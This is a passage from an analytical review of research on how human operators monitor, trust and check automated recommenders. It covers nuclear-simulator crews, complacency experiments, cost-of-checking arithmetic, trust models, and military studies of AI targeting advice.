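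Endsley's explanation for the mixed results is that automation frees attention, which people can give either to the situation or to something else. Awareness may therefore rise when they have nothing else to do and fall when other tasks compete for their attention. This fits the pilots in Bainbridge's paper who planned more deeply on autopilot during an emergency in their own aircraft. It fits Endsley's own experiments less well. Awareness fell among the navigation students, who had only one task, and rose slightly among participants in the 2004 experiment, who had other tasks. The meta-analysis also found no effect of the number of tasks, but it included so few experiments that it could easily have missed one.

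How long the automation is switched on seems to matter less than what it does. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* reports an experiment in which 30 people ran a control simulation while also watching gauges. The experiment compared five levels of automation and varied how much of the session the automation was active, from none to all. This share of time had little effect on awareness or performance compared with the level, although it did affect workload. In Endsley's conundrum, "more automation" covers both longer use and higher levels, and this result is a reason to separate them. However, results from a single session are weak evidence about years of use.

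### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most of the 18 experiments tested students on simplified tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked at only the four that did not, and found hardly any evidence of the trade-off. The table shows the correlation between degree of automation and each outcome.

| Participants | Routine performance | Awareness |
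|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing unmanned aircraft | −0.82 | 0 |
| Military personnel supervising several unmanned aircraft | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | not measured |

The zeros are weak evidence against a fall in awareness. Endsley points out that the first of these studies had six participants and the second only three in each condition. Performance in both tended in the direction the trade-off predicts, but not significantly. The personnel in the first study were also new to the task and so hardly experts.

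Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can rank degrees of automation in a real workplace. Several airlines tried to define levels of automation for their cockpits and gave up, because pilots can switch the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic throttle on and off separately, in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. If a system's degree of automation is undefined, it makes no sense to say that awareness falls as that degree rises, though a designer can still ask whether adding a particular function lowers awareness.

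By then Jamieson and Skraaning had spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies, and in 2018 they gave a talk titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Their main evidence came in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), which tested the trade-off with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator that reproduces the control room of a nuclear plant.

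Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system to carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. Such systems replace paper instructions. They can keep the operator's place, check that the operator has the right component, do calculations and show only the steps that apply (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*). Each crew worked once by hand and once at each of three degrees of automation. Every scenario included a valve that failed to close, which the crew had to notice and deal with.

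Afterwards the operators judged how important each of eight plant measurements had been. Their scores on this test of awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the effect was large. In Jamieson and Skraaning's early figures, released in 2018, the trend accounted for about 30% of the variation that remained after the analysis removed other sources. Crews with more automation handled the stuck valve no worse, but their workload was no lower. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems."

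### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Human Factors* with five objections. Endsley joined the dispute in 2024 and accepted four of them.

The objection that Endsley rejected is that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. The trade-off predicts trouble when operators lose their support system or when it gives them wrong advice, and a working aid might help a crew manage a broken valve. Endsley thought the test was still relevant because many real automation failures begin in the underlying equipment. Jamieson and Skraaning argued similarly and later proposed a taxonomy of automation failures that includes such cases. For recommenders, though, the objection seems right. The failure that matters most in the targeting case is a mistaken list, whereas the nuclear crews' situation was more like having a correct list and an aircraft with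 a jammed bomb release.

A second objection, from Wickens and colleagues, is that the awareness test partly measured general knowledge of the plant and missed the changing values that operators need when something goes wrong. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that nobody had validated the test, and that the crews took it after each run, when they had probably worked out what had happened. A more automated procedure may also have shown the crews which measurements to watch. The higher scores are therefore poor evidence that awareness of the plant's state rose, and no evidence that it fell.

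The crews' own ratings did support the trade-off. They reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, a statistically reliable trend. Wickens and colleagues complain that Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these ratings because performance had not changed. Self-ratings are suspect mostly because people overrate themselves when things go well. These crews handled the fault as well as ever but still reported feeling less involved, so their ratings are harder to dismiss. However, they may just have disliked the more automated procedures.

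The experiment was also small, with only eight crews. At that size, a comparison between two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the within-crew differences, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of performance. However, low statistical power can't explain why awareness scores rose significantly. Endsley doubted that result too, because the margins of error for the four conditions overlapped. But every crew worked in every condition, so a consistent change within crews could be significant even if those margins overlapped.

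The last objection is that Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare it with how the crews handled the fault. This is a serious gap in a test of the trade-off, but it matters less for the narrower question of whether awareness falls.

Endsley raised further doubts in 2024. Every scenario involved a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews may have been expecting another. They had no other tasks to distract them, and they were working through a checklist, which operators may be less likely to lose track of. The display may also have made the automation's actions unusually clear.

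Jamieson and Skraaning replied to their critics that null results are also evidence. They think whoever predicts an effect has to demonstrate it, and they suspect that this one is trivially small outside the laboratory. Endsley responded that the trade-off is probabilistic, so a few contrary studies don't refute it, and that it appears in real accidents. Endsley found a loss of awareness or an operator who was out of the loop in 58% of 26 listed accidents and incidents involving aircraft automation. However, a list of accidents can't show that crews lose more awareness as automation increases.

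A claim about probabilities needs an estimate of them, and neither side has a good one for expert crews. Reanalysing the existing studies with Bayes factors would help. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data, so it can distinguish evidence that automation has no effect from a lack of evidence. Wickens and colleagues themselves call it an open issue whether the trade-off applies to complex real work.

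### Experiments with AI assistants

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues that bears on the same question outside control rooms, using AI tools that take notes for people. Highly automated note-taking saved effort at the time but reduced how much people later understood and remembered, while intermediate help could keep them more engaged. The generation effect would predict roughly this pattern. The findings may overstate the danger for operators, who can look at the screen again and don't usually need to recall its contents afterwards. The loss of understanding is more worrying than the loss of memory, because rereading a recommendation does not explain why it might be wrong.

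*Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* studied recommenders directly. Participants made the final decision on an AI system's suggestions, and their awareness rose when the experimenters gave them relevant information that the system had used to produce those suggestions. The experiment varied what operators knew but not the system's share of the task, so it does not test the trade-off. It suggests, however, that operators can gain some awareness by seeing the information behind a recommendation. For example, analysts can try to work out why a site ranks first on a target list only if they have the intercepts and images behind it. If operators also need a reason to work with such information, as the navigation experiment suggests, having to make the final decision may have given these participants one.

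## What happens to monitoring when the recommender is rarely wrong?

An operator who has checked a system's advice two hundred times and found it right every time will probably put less effort into the next check. Many human factors researchers call this complacency, but others object that it may be a sensible use of time.

### How attention moves away

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on where operators direct their attention.

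Monitoring usually starts to decline when the operator has other work to do. A targeting analyst whose only task is to study a ranked list has time to open the sources behind it. An analyst who must also answer the radio and brief a superior opens fewer sources, or reads them less carefully, because the list is the one job that seems to get done without help. The list is usually right, so the analyst saves effort without apparent harm, which makes a lighter check more likely next time. Luedtke and Moebus call a similar process learned carelessness. Each correct list also increases the analyst's trust, which has the same effect.

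A failure reverses the process, but only if the analyst notices it. Someone who catches half the errors of a system that is right 98% of the time will think it is right 99% of the time. Lighter checking therefore makes the system look better than it is, which seems to justify checking even less.

According to the review, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias also affects teams, so adding a colleague does not guarantee an independent check.

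### Steady and varying reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the founding experiment in 1993. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gave an early report of it. In a flight simulation, twenty-four adults kept a target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel in several tanks, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, one gauge's pointer drifted out of place. The computer normally detected and corrected this. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to press a key.

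For half the participants, the computer's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them, and 9 of 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. Participants whose computer varied in reliability detected 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those whose computer was constant.

The gap was statistically significant from the second block onwards. For the last twenty minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. The constant-reliability group then improved, but still did worse than the variable-reliability group. In a further experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. This fits the view that competing tasks draw attention away from the gauges.

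The researchers explained the result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and the attitude hardens each time the device behaves the same way. If a computer keeps changing, the attitude cannot harden.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about how a system's level of reliability affects monitoring than about the effect of keeping that level constant. Within the constant group, people whose computer missed 7 of 16 malfunctions monitored about as badly as people whose computer missed 2. With only six people at each level, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference. The researchers suggested that complacency could also be a problem at reliabilities of 99% or more, but they did not test systems that reliable.

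### Three routes to a commission error

The computer in that experiment did its task on its own, whereas Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied systems that give advice. They had 56 engineering students look after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, where nine faults could upset the oxygen or nitrogen supply. When an alarm came on, the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair.

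Fourteen students worked by hand. The other 42 had a recommender that named the fault. For a third of them it did nothing more, for another third it also listed what to do, and for the rest it carried out the whole plan once the student approved. Students could verify most diagnoses by clicking on two to four readings, but for the most complex faults they also had to intervene in the system and see what happened.

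The recommender diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then got one wrong. The researchers had warned the students that it was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Even so, 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students working by hand identified the same fault correctly.

The recommender still improved students' overall accuracy. Those who used it diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those working by hand. Including the 19th fault, which the recommender misdiagnosed, that comes to about 18.6 correct out of 19 with the recommender and 17.3 without.

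These errors showed no clear difference by how much the recommender did. In groups of 14 students, six followed the wrong diagnosis when the recommender only named the fault, seven when it also listed actions, and five when it carried them out. The routine-failure trade-off would predict the most errors in the last group, but the groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. On average, students with a recommender opened 93.5% of the readings they needed, and this stayed stable over the two hours. They did stop opening readings that were useful but not essential, which seems sensible. Checking was less complete for complex faults (91.1%) than for simple ones (97.6%). Students with the most automated version were especially likely to skip the interventions that complex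 faults required.

Students who caught the mistake spent longer looking at each reading than they had when the recommender was right, while those who missed the mistake spent no longer than usual.

The team then ran a second experiment with 88 students, using only the most automated recommender. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped, much as it does in SAGAT. The student had to say which readings they had checked and how those readings related to each other. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis.

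| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| Had not checked everything necessary | 7 | 6 |
| Had checked everything, but could not report it correctly | not tested | 4 |
| Had checked everything and knew it contradicted the diagnosis | not tested | 1 |

Manzey and colleagues conclude that operators can make a commission error in three ways. They may check incompletely, which is complacency in the usual sense. They may know the contrary evidence but discount it, as one student did without being able to give a clear reason. Or they may open the right readings without taking them in. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had similar trouble recalling what they had checked.

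The evidence for looking without seeing is suggestive but comes from four people. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it was much lower. Normal flow was a sign of the fault the recommender had wrongly diagnosed. They may have paid no attention to the reading and inferred the answer from the diagnosis when asked. Or they may have interpreted the reading in light of the diagnosis, as Endsley's account of anchoring would predict. Manzey and colleagues think such confirmation bias was unlikely in the first experiment, because the students were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. But students who expected a normal value might have misread even those readings.

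Half of the 88 students had seen the recommender fail once, at the start of the session. Of these 44, 2 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure also checked more of the necessary readings (97.4% compared with 92.0%) and kept doing so as their trust recovered. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These results suggest that experiencing a failure can at least make it rarer, although the difference between nine errors and two is too small to show by how much.

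Students did not follow wrong advice more often after a longer run of correct advice. Among those who had never seen a failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 after twenty. If carelessness builds up with each success, the second number should be higher. Perhaps attention shifts early and then levels off. In the gauge experiment, too, the gap appeared within about twenty minutes. Part of the change may also take months, which no laboratory session can reproduce.

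### When the system fails only once

Operators of very reliable systems can't count on early failures to keep them careful. Bowden and colleagues examined this situation in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (2023). Participants managed simulated air traffic while automation found and resolved conflicts between aircraft, until it missed one. The researchers varied only how reliable they told participants the automation would be, not how reliable it had actually been.

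When participants expected the automation to have low reliability, they were better at detecting the conflict it missed. So expectations can affect monitoring even when everyone has seen the same flawless record. Operators of very reliable recommenders may therefore have to learn from someone else where the recommender fails. The automation also reduced participants' workload, but they felt less engaged and did no better at the tasks it left to them.

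Another possible safeguard is a simpler aid alongside the main one. Researchers at the University of Western Australia study such combinations in simulated air traffic control. A simpler aid might point out a conflict and leave the participant to resolve it, while a more automated one resolves the conflict itself. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes one of their simulators. One screen shows a map of the airspace, and the other shows each aircraft's altitude and route and a log of what the participant and the automation have done.

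In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), Bowden and colleagues conclude that providing both a more automated aid and a simpler one could help when the more automated aid fails and the simpler one keeps working. If both fail, having the second aid could make things worse, because an operator used to seeing a warning may take its absence as confirmation that nothing is wrong.

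The value of a second aid depends on how often the two fail together. If each misses one conflict in a hundred and their failures are independent, both will miss the same conflict once in ten thousand cases. If they use the same faulty radar data, they could both miss the same conflict as often as once in a hundred cases, and the operator would then have two displays wrongly showing no conflict instead of one.

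### When the system gets worse without warning

A recommender can also become less reliable without any single obvious failure, for instance because the enemy has changed its camouflage since the system learned to recognise vehicles. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how well people notice this. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of twelve scenarios, they first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 trials. They then worked through up to 100 more, verifying its outputs and pressing a button if they thought it had become persistently worse. Its reliability started at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points.

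The fitted curves imply the following chances that a typical participant would report a decline within 100 trials.

| Starting reliability | No decline | Down 5 points | Down 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

People took time to notice even the larger decline, a ten-point drop. After 20 trials, the chance that a person had reported it was only about 14% at either starting level.

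Tan and colleagues summarise the results as a threshold, the decline at which the probability of a report reaches 50%. After 100 trials, the threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. They suggest that high initial reliability makes people more likely to dismiss early errors as chance.

But a low threshold doesn't necessarily mean good detection. With the less reliable aid, participants had a 31% chance of reporting a decline that had not happened, and this readiness to report also lowers the threshold. D-prime measures the ability to detect a decline separately from the readiness to report one. For a five-point decline, it is about 1.0 for the aid that started at 75% and 1.5 for the one that started at 90%. People using the better aid were less ready to report a decline, but they were better at telling whether one had happened.

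Error counts help explain why. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes about 10 errors in 100 trials, give or take 3, so 15 errors stand out. At 75%, it makes about 25, give or take 4, so 30 is less unusual. Participants did roughly as well as someone could by counting errors. On this evidence, high reliability made them more cautious about reporting a decline but not less attentive.

That advantage disappears when errors become very rare. Suppose a recommender's reliability falls from 99.9% to 99.8%. Its error rate has doubled, but an operator who counts errors would need about 3,400 cases to notice the change as reliably as Tan's participants noticed a fall from 90% to 85%. The operator would have to check every case and catch every error. Tan's participants were told to watch for a decline and verified the aid's outputs as they went, so most operators would probably take longer.

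### When is a check worth its cost?

Checking takes time that the operator could spend on something else. A check is worth its cost if

error rate × chance of detection × loss from an error > cost of a check

Suppose a check costs 5, an undetected error costs 1,000, and a check catches 80% of errors. Checking then saves more than it costs, on average, when the error rate is above 5 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.625%. The table compares two recommenders over 10,000 cases, one with an error rate above this threshold and one below it.

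| Error rate | Operator checks | Cost of checking | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | every case | 50,000 | 20 | 70,000 |
| 1% | no cases | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 0.6% | every case | 50,000 | 12 | 62,000 |
| 0.6% | no cases | 0 | 60 | 60,000 |

The operator should check everything with the first recommender and nothing with the better one. The total cost then falls from 70,000 to 60,000, but the number of undetected errors rises from 20 to 60. If the operator continues to check nothing, that number falls back to 20 only when the error rate reaches 0.2%.

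Evidence from the space-capsule task suggests that people check more when checking does not delay their work. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues in which the most automated recommender acted by itself after a fixed interval unless the participant vetoed it. Participants spent more time checking this version than one that left the actions to them. They had to wait anyway, so checking took no extra time. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, the most automated recommender started work as soon as the student approved, and students with that version spent the least time checking. The formula would predict this contrast, although practice effects and differences in time pressure make the earlier study hard to interpret.

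### Is less monitoring complacency?

Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove an operator was complacent. Even an operator who divides their attention optimally among several instruments will be looking at the wrong one when some failures occur. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often. Moray and Inagaki call optimal monitoring "eutactic".

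By this calculation, an operator who stops checking when the error rate falls to 0.6% is not complacent, despite missing three times as many errors as before, while one who stops at 1% is complacent. Counting missed errors can't distinguish the two, so an experiment that reports only detection rates does not show complacency by this standard.

The gauge experiment offers some further evidence that the constant group monitored less than it should have. That group did not do measurably better at steering or managing fuel than the other group, which detected far more failures, so it does not seem to have neglected the gauges in order to do something more useful. However, the researchers had told everyone to focus on steering and fuel and had not specified a penalty for missing a malfunction, so participants had to guess how much the gauges mattered.

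*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies Moray and Inagaki's standard more directly, with a model of the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one task is automated. In this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. Similarly, the checking formula calls for checking every case at any error rate above 0.625%. The paper applied the model to earlier data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it less so. They may simply have been learning the task.

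Opening the evidence without paying attention to it is harder to defend as a sensible saving, because a student who opens every reading has already done most of the work of a check. Suppose inattention halves the chance of detection, from 80% to 40%. At an error rate of 1%, a check that still costs 5 now saves only 4 on average. Over 10,000 cases, checking everything this way would cost 110,000, compared with 100,000 for checking nothing. Operators whose employers require them to click through the evidence every time may end up in this position.

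The optimal amount of checking also depends on whose losses are counted. An analyst spends time and effort on each check, while civilians may suffer most of the harm from a wrong target. If the analyst feels only a tenth of the loss, checking seems worthwhile to them only above an error rate of 6.25%. They may then be checking the optimal amount for themselves but far too little for everyone else. If the loss from an error were 100,000 instead of 1,000, checking would be worthwhile at error rates down to about 0.006%, so even a very reliable recommender would need a check every time.

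The operator also usually doesn't know the error rate. An operator who stops checking when the rate is 0.6% won't notice if an update raises it to 2%. Checking a random 500 of the 10,000 cases would cost 2,500 and, at the old rate, catch 2.4 errors on average, saving 2,400, for a net cost of 100. At the new rate, the same sample would turn up about eight errors, giving the operator some chance of noticing the change.

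Knowing where the errors occur is worth far more. Suppose the sun is low in a tenth of cases, and the recommender is wrong in 5.1% of those and 0.1% of the rest, which gives the 0.6% average. An operator who knows this can check only the 1,000 low-sun cases. That costs 5,000 and leaves about 19 errors undetected, so the total cost is about 24,000 instead of 60,000.

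## Does operators' trust keep pace with what the system can do?

Operators rarely know a recommender's error rate, so how carefully they check its advice depends partly on how much they trust it. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour (with a recommender, acting on its advice), because trust is only one influence on what people do. An operator may trust an aid but lack the time to set it up, and a targeting analyst with forty sites to review before a deadline may approve recommendations they distrust.

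Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

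An operator whose trust matches a system's average reliability can still rely on it at the wrong times. If the system errs mostly in low sun, an analyst who trusts it equally at noon and at dusk will check its output too much at noon and too little at dusk. The analyst's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, meaning that trust is tied to particular functions of a system or particular times. They also describe resolution, which is how precisely an operator's trust reflects differences in capability. When resolution is poor, an analyst trusts a system that errs once in a thousand cases about as much as one that errs once in fifty.

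Trust and monitoring can also change separately. The space-capsule students who saw an early failure kept checking thoroughly even as their trust recovered, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown that the failure was still affecting their behavior.

### Why one failure outweighs one success

People adjust their trust after each experience with a system, and *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a consistent finding that failures change trust more than successes do. Arithmetic explains part of this. If an aid has been right in 95 of 100 cases, one more success raises its record from 95% to 95.05%, while a failure lowers it to 94.06%. The failure changes the record 19 times as much because it was less expected. An operator who reacts more strongly to failures is therefore not necessarily biased, although the sharp falls in trust that experimenters see after one or two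 failures are probably larger than the arithmetic justifies.

One explanation for the excess is that people expect machines to be perfect but know that humans make mistakes, so their trust collapses when a machine errs. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term "algorithm aversion" for a related pattern, in which people who have seen an algorithm err avoid it even when it forecasts better than a person.

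Other evidence points the opposite way. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites experiments by Dijkstra and colleagues in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an expert system rather than a human. They kept this preference after seeing the system make mistakes.

People's trust in a machine may depend more on what it is compared with than on the machine itself. Three later experiments, with about 270 to 280 people in each, gave participants advice on loans, X-ray images or a chemical plant. The adviser was an AI, an ordinary decision-support system or a human expert, and for half the participants it made one obvious mistake. Participants trusted the human most in all three experiments. On the X-ray task, average trust was 83 out of 100 for the human, 66 for the AI and 70 for the ordinary system. A mistake did not damage trust in the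 machines more than trust in the human. Earlier experiments that found high expectations of machines had often compared them with a human novice, and people preferred the software, as one would expect.

Calling the software "AI" made little difference to trust, although the experimenters had expected people to credit an AI with more expertise because it can learn. Participants also underestimated how reliable their advisers were. On the X-ray task, their average estimate was 77%, when the advice had been right in either 90% or 100% of cases.

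### A simple model of trust

A small model, offered only as an illustration, shows what happens to trust when failures count for more. Let trust, T, run from 0 to 1. After a success it rises by a fraction a of its shortfall from 1, and after a failure it falls by a fraction b of its current level:

success: T becomes T + a(1 − T)

failure: T becomes T − bT

If the system errs at a rate e, trust settles around the level at which average gains and losses balance:

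T = (1 − e)a / [(1 − e)a + eb]

The table uses a = 0.02 and b = 0.2, so that a failure has ten times the weight of a success.

| Error rate | Reliability | Long-run trust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Long-run trust falls far short of reliability for the worst system and almost matches it for the best. If successes and failures had equal weight (a = b), trust would settle at the system's reliability, so the shortfall comes entirely from the extra weight on failures. Even at a 1% error rate, one failure lowers trust from 0.91 to 0.73, and returning to 0.91 then takes about 54 successes in a row.

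In this model, overtrust can't last if operators notice every failure, but failures they miss count as successes. If a system errs in 10% of cases, an operator who notices half the errors settles at a trust level of about 0.66, while one who notices 5% of them settles at 0.95, above the system's reliability of 0.90. So a rule that makes operators judge the errors they notice too harshly can still produce overtrust if they notice few enough.

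A trust rating of 0.9 does not mean the operator believes the system is right 90% of the time, so comparing the last two columns assumes that the two scales match. The model treats every failure alike, although trust falls further when a failure leads to a bad outcome. It also leaves out operators' confidence in their own ability, what colleagues say about the system, and the kinds of cases in which the system fails.

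It also assumes that the thousandth failure lowers trust as much as the first. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) presents a more realistic model, in which a person's good and bad experiences have separate weights and average trust is the weighted total of successes divided by the weighted total of all experiences. If a success counts 1 and a failure 10, trust after 100 cases with one failure is 99/109, or 0.91, and a second failure lowers it to 0.83. After 1,000 cases with ten failures, trust is also 0.91, but the next failure lowers it only to 0.90. Trust also stabilises this way in experiments. The trust of an operator with years of experience will therefore be slow to respond if the system changes.

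### What soldiers and civilians do with military advice

Critics of military AI often fear that people will approve whatever a targeting system recommends. Three large experiments give a less simple picture.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The survey described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

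Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The survey measured their background in AI through knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overreliance among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

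The curve alone doesn't establish that. Switching is a mistake only when the first answer was right, and low switching among the best informed could also reflect aversion. Few people were at that end of the curve, and only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Participants who had done badly during practice provide better support. The share of their switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

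People also switched less when they had reason to trust themselves. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every round wrong. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would give 2.5. Most people in this survey therefore had almost no skill at the task, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser they believe is trained.

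In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the public. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice by eye, the estimated chance of switching to a wrong AI answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

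Stated trust does not explain this difference. Cadets scored slightly higher on average than the public on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 compared with 0.59), and scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The questionnaire asked whether AI is exciting, sinister or beneficial as well as whether it is accurate. Cadets were more excited about AI than the public but less inclined to think it more accurate than humans, and the average score does not show this combination.

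Skill is a more likely explanation. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill. People who are usually right at first also have more chances to be misled, because wrong advice contradicts them more often, yet the cadets followed it less.

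The comparison provides little evidence about what caused the difference. The public respondents came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were mostly men, had studied AI, and knew they might one day use such systems in combat. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training, but the researchers did not train anyone or compare cadets before and after a course. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military.

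Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets had been told. But the experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Operators who respond well to accurate labels may also be easier to mislead with false ones.

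The paper also reports algorithm aversion, which it defines as failing to follow correct advice, in about 45% of trials in both groups, compared with automation bias in 9% of trials for the public and 4% for cadets. This seems to overstate aversion, because the analysis appears to count nearly every trial with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's initial answer and keeping that answer was not a rejection of the advice. Each cadet saw five easier pictures and had a four in nine chance of AI advice on each, so 236 cadets should have received advice about 524 times. The analysis includes 516 trials.

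### Approving a strike

The third project tested soldiers on a decision closer to the targeting analyst's. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross report two experiments that tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier quotes in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

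These results are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendations to a person's, but weaker evidence that they assess a machine's recommendations well. Suppose participants approved 70% of strikes recommended by officers and 60% of those recommended by software, without examining either set. The gap would look like algorithm aversion, even though participants accepted most of the software's advice without checking it. To detect automation bias, an experimenter has to observe what people do when the advice is wrong and they could have found out.

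| | Nine-country survey | West Point | Israeli personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Own or enemy aircraft | Own or enemy aircraft | Whether to approve a strike |
| Stakes in the scenario | Misidentifying an aircraft | Misidentifying an aircraft | Killing people, including civilians |
| Own answer before advice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measure | Changing the answer | Changing the answer, and whether the advice was right | Willingness to approve |
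| Main finding | Switching peaks with modest AI background | Cadets follow wrong advice less than civilians | Less approval for software than for officers |

The stakes could explain much of the difference. A participant who refuses a strike avoids responsibility for civilian deaths, while one who rejects advice about an aircraft may misidentify it. Refusing is also the cautious choice in the Israeli experiments, so doubts about the software and reluctance to kill both give participants a reason to refuse. In the aircraft task, neither answer is generally safer. People who have already committed to an answer also have a reason to defend it, and the Israeli participants had no such reason.

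All three projects measured how people treat an adviser that is new to them, a limitation that matters more as systems become more reliable. No participant used the same system for months and saw it be right hundreds of times. The surveys also couldn't reproduce a night shift with other work to do. A soldier who is wary of a targeting system in the first week could be checking its recommendations much less carefully by the tenth.

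### Upgrades move the errors

Operators who start with an unreliable system may not come to trust a better version. In experiments where an aid improved while people used it, trust fell among those whose aid started at 50% reliability but rose among those whose aid improved from 70% to 100%. The illustrative model behaves similarly. At a 50% error rate, trust approaches 0.09, and even a flawless replacement would then need about a hundred cases to raise it to 0.88.

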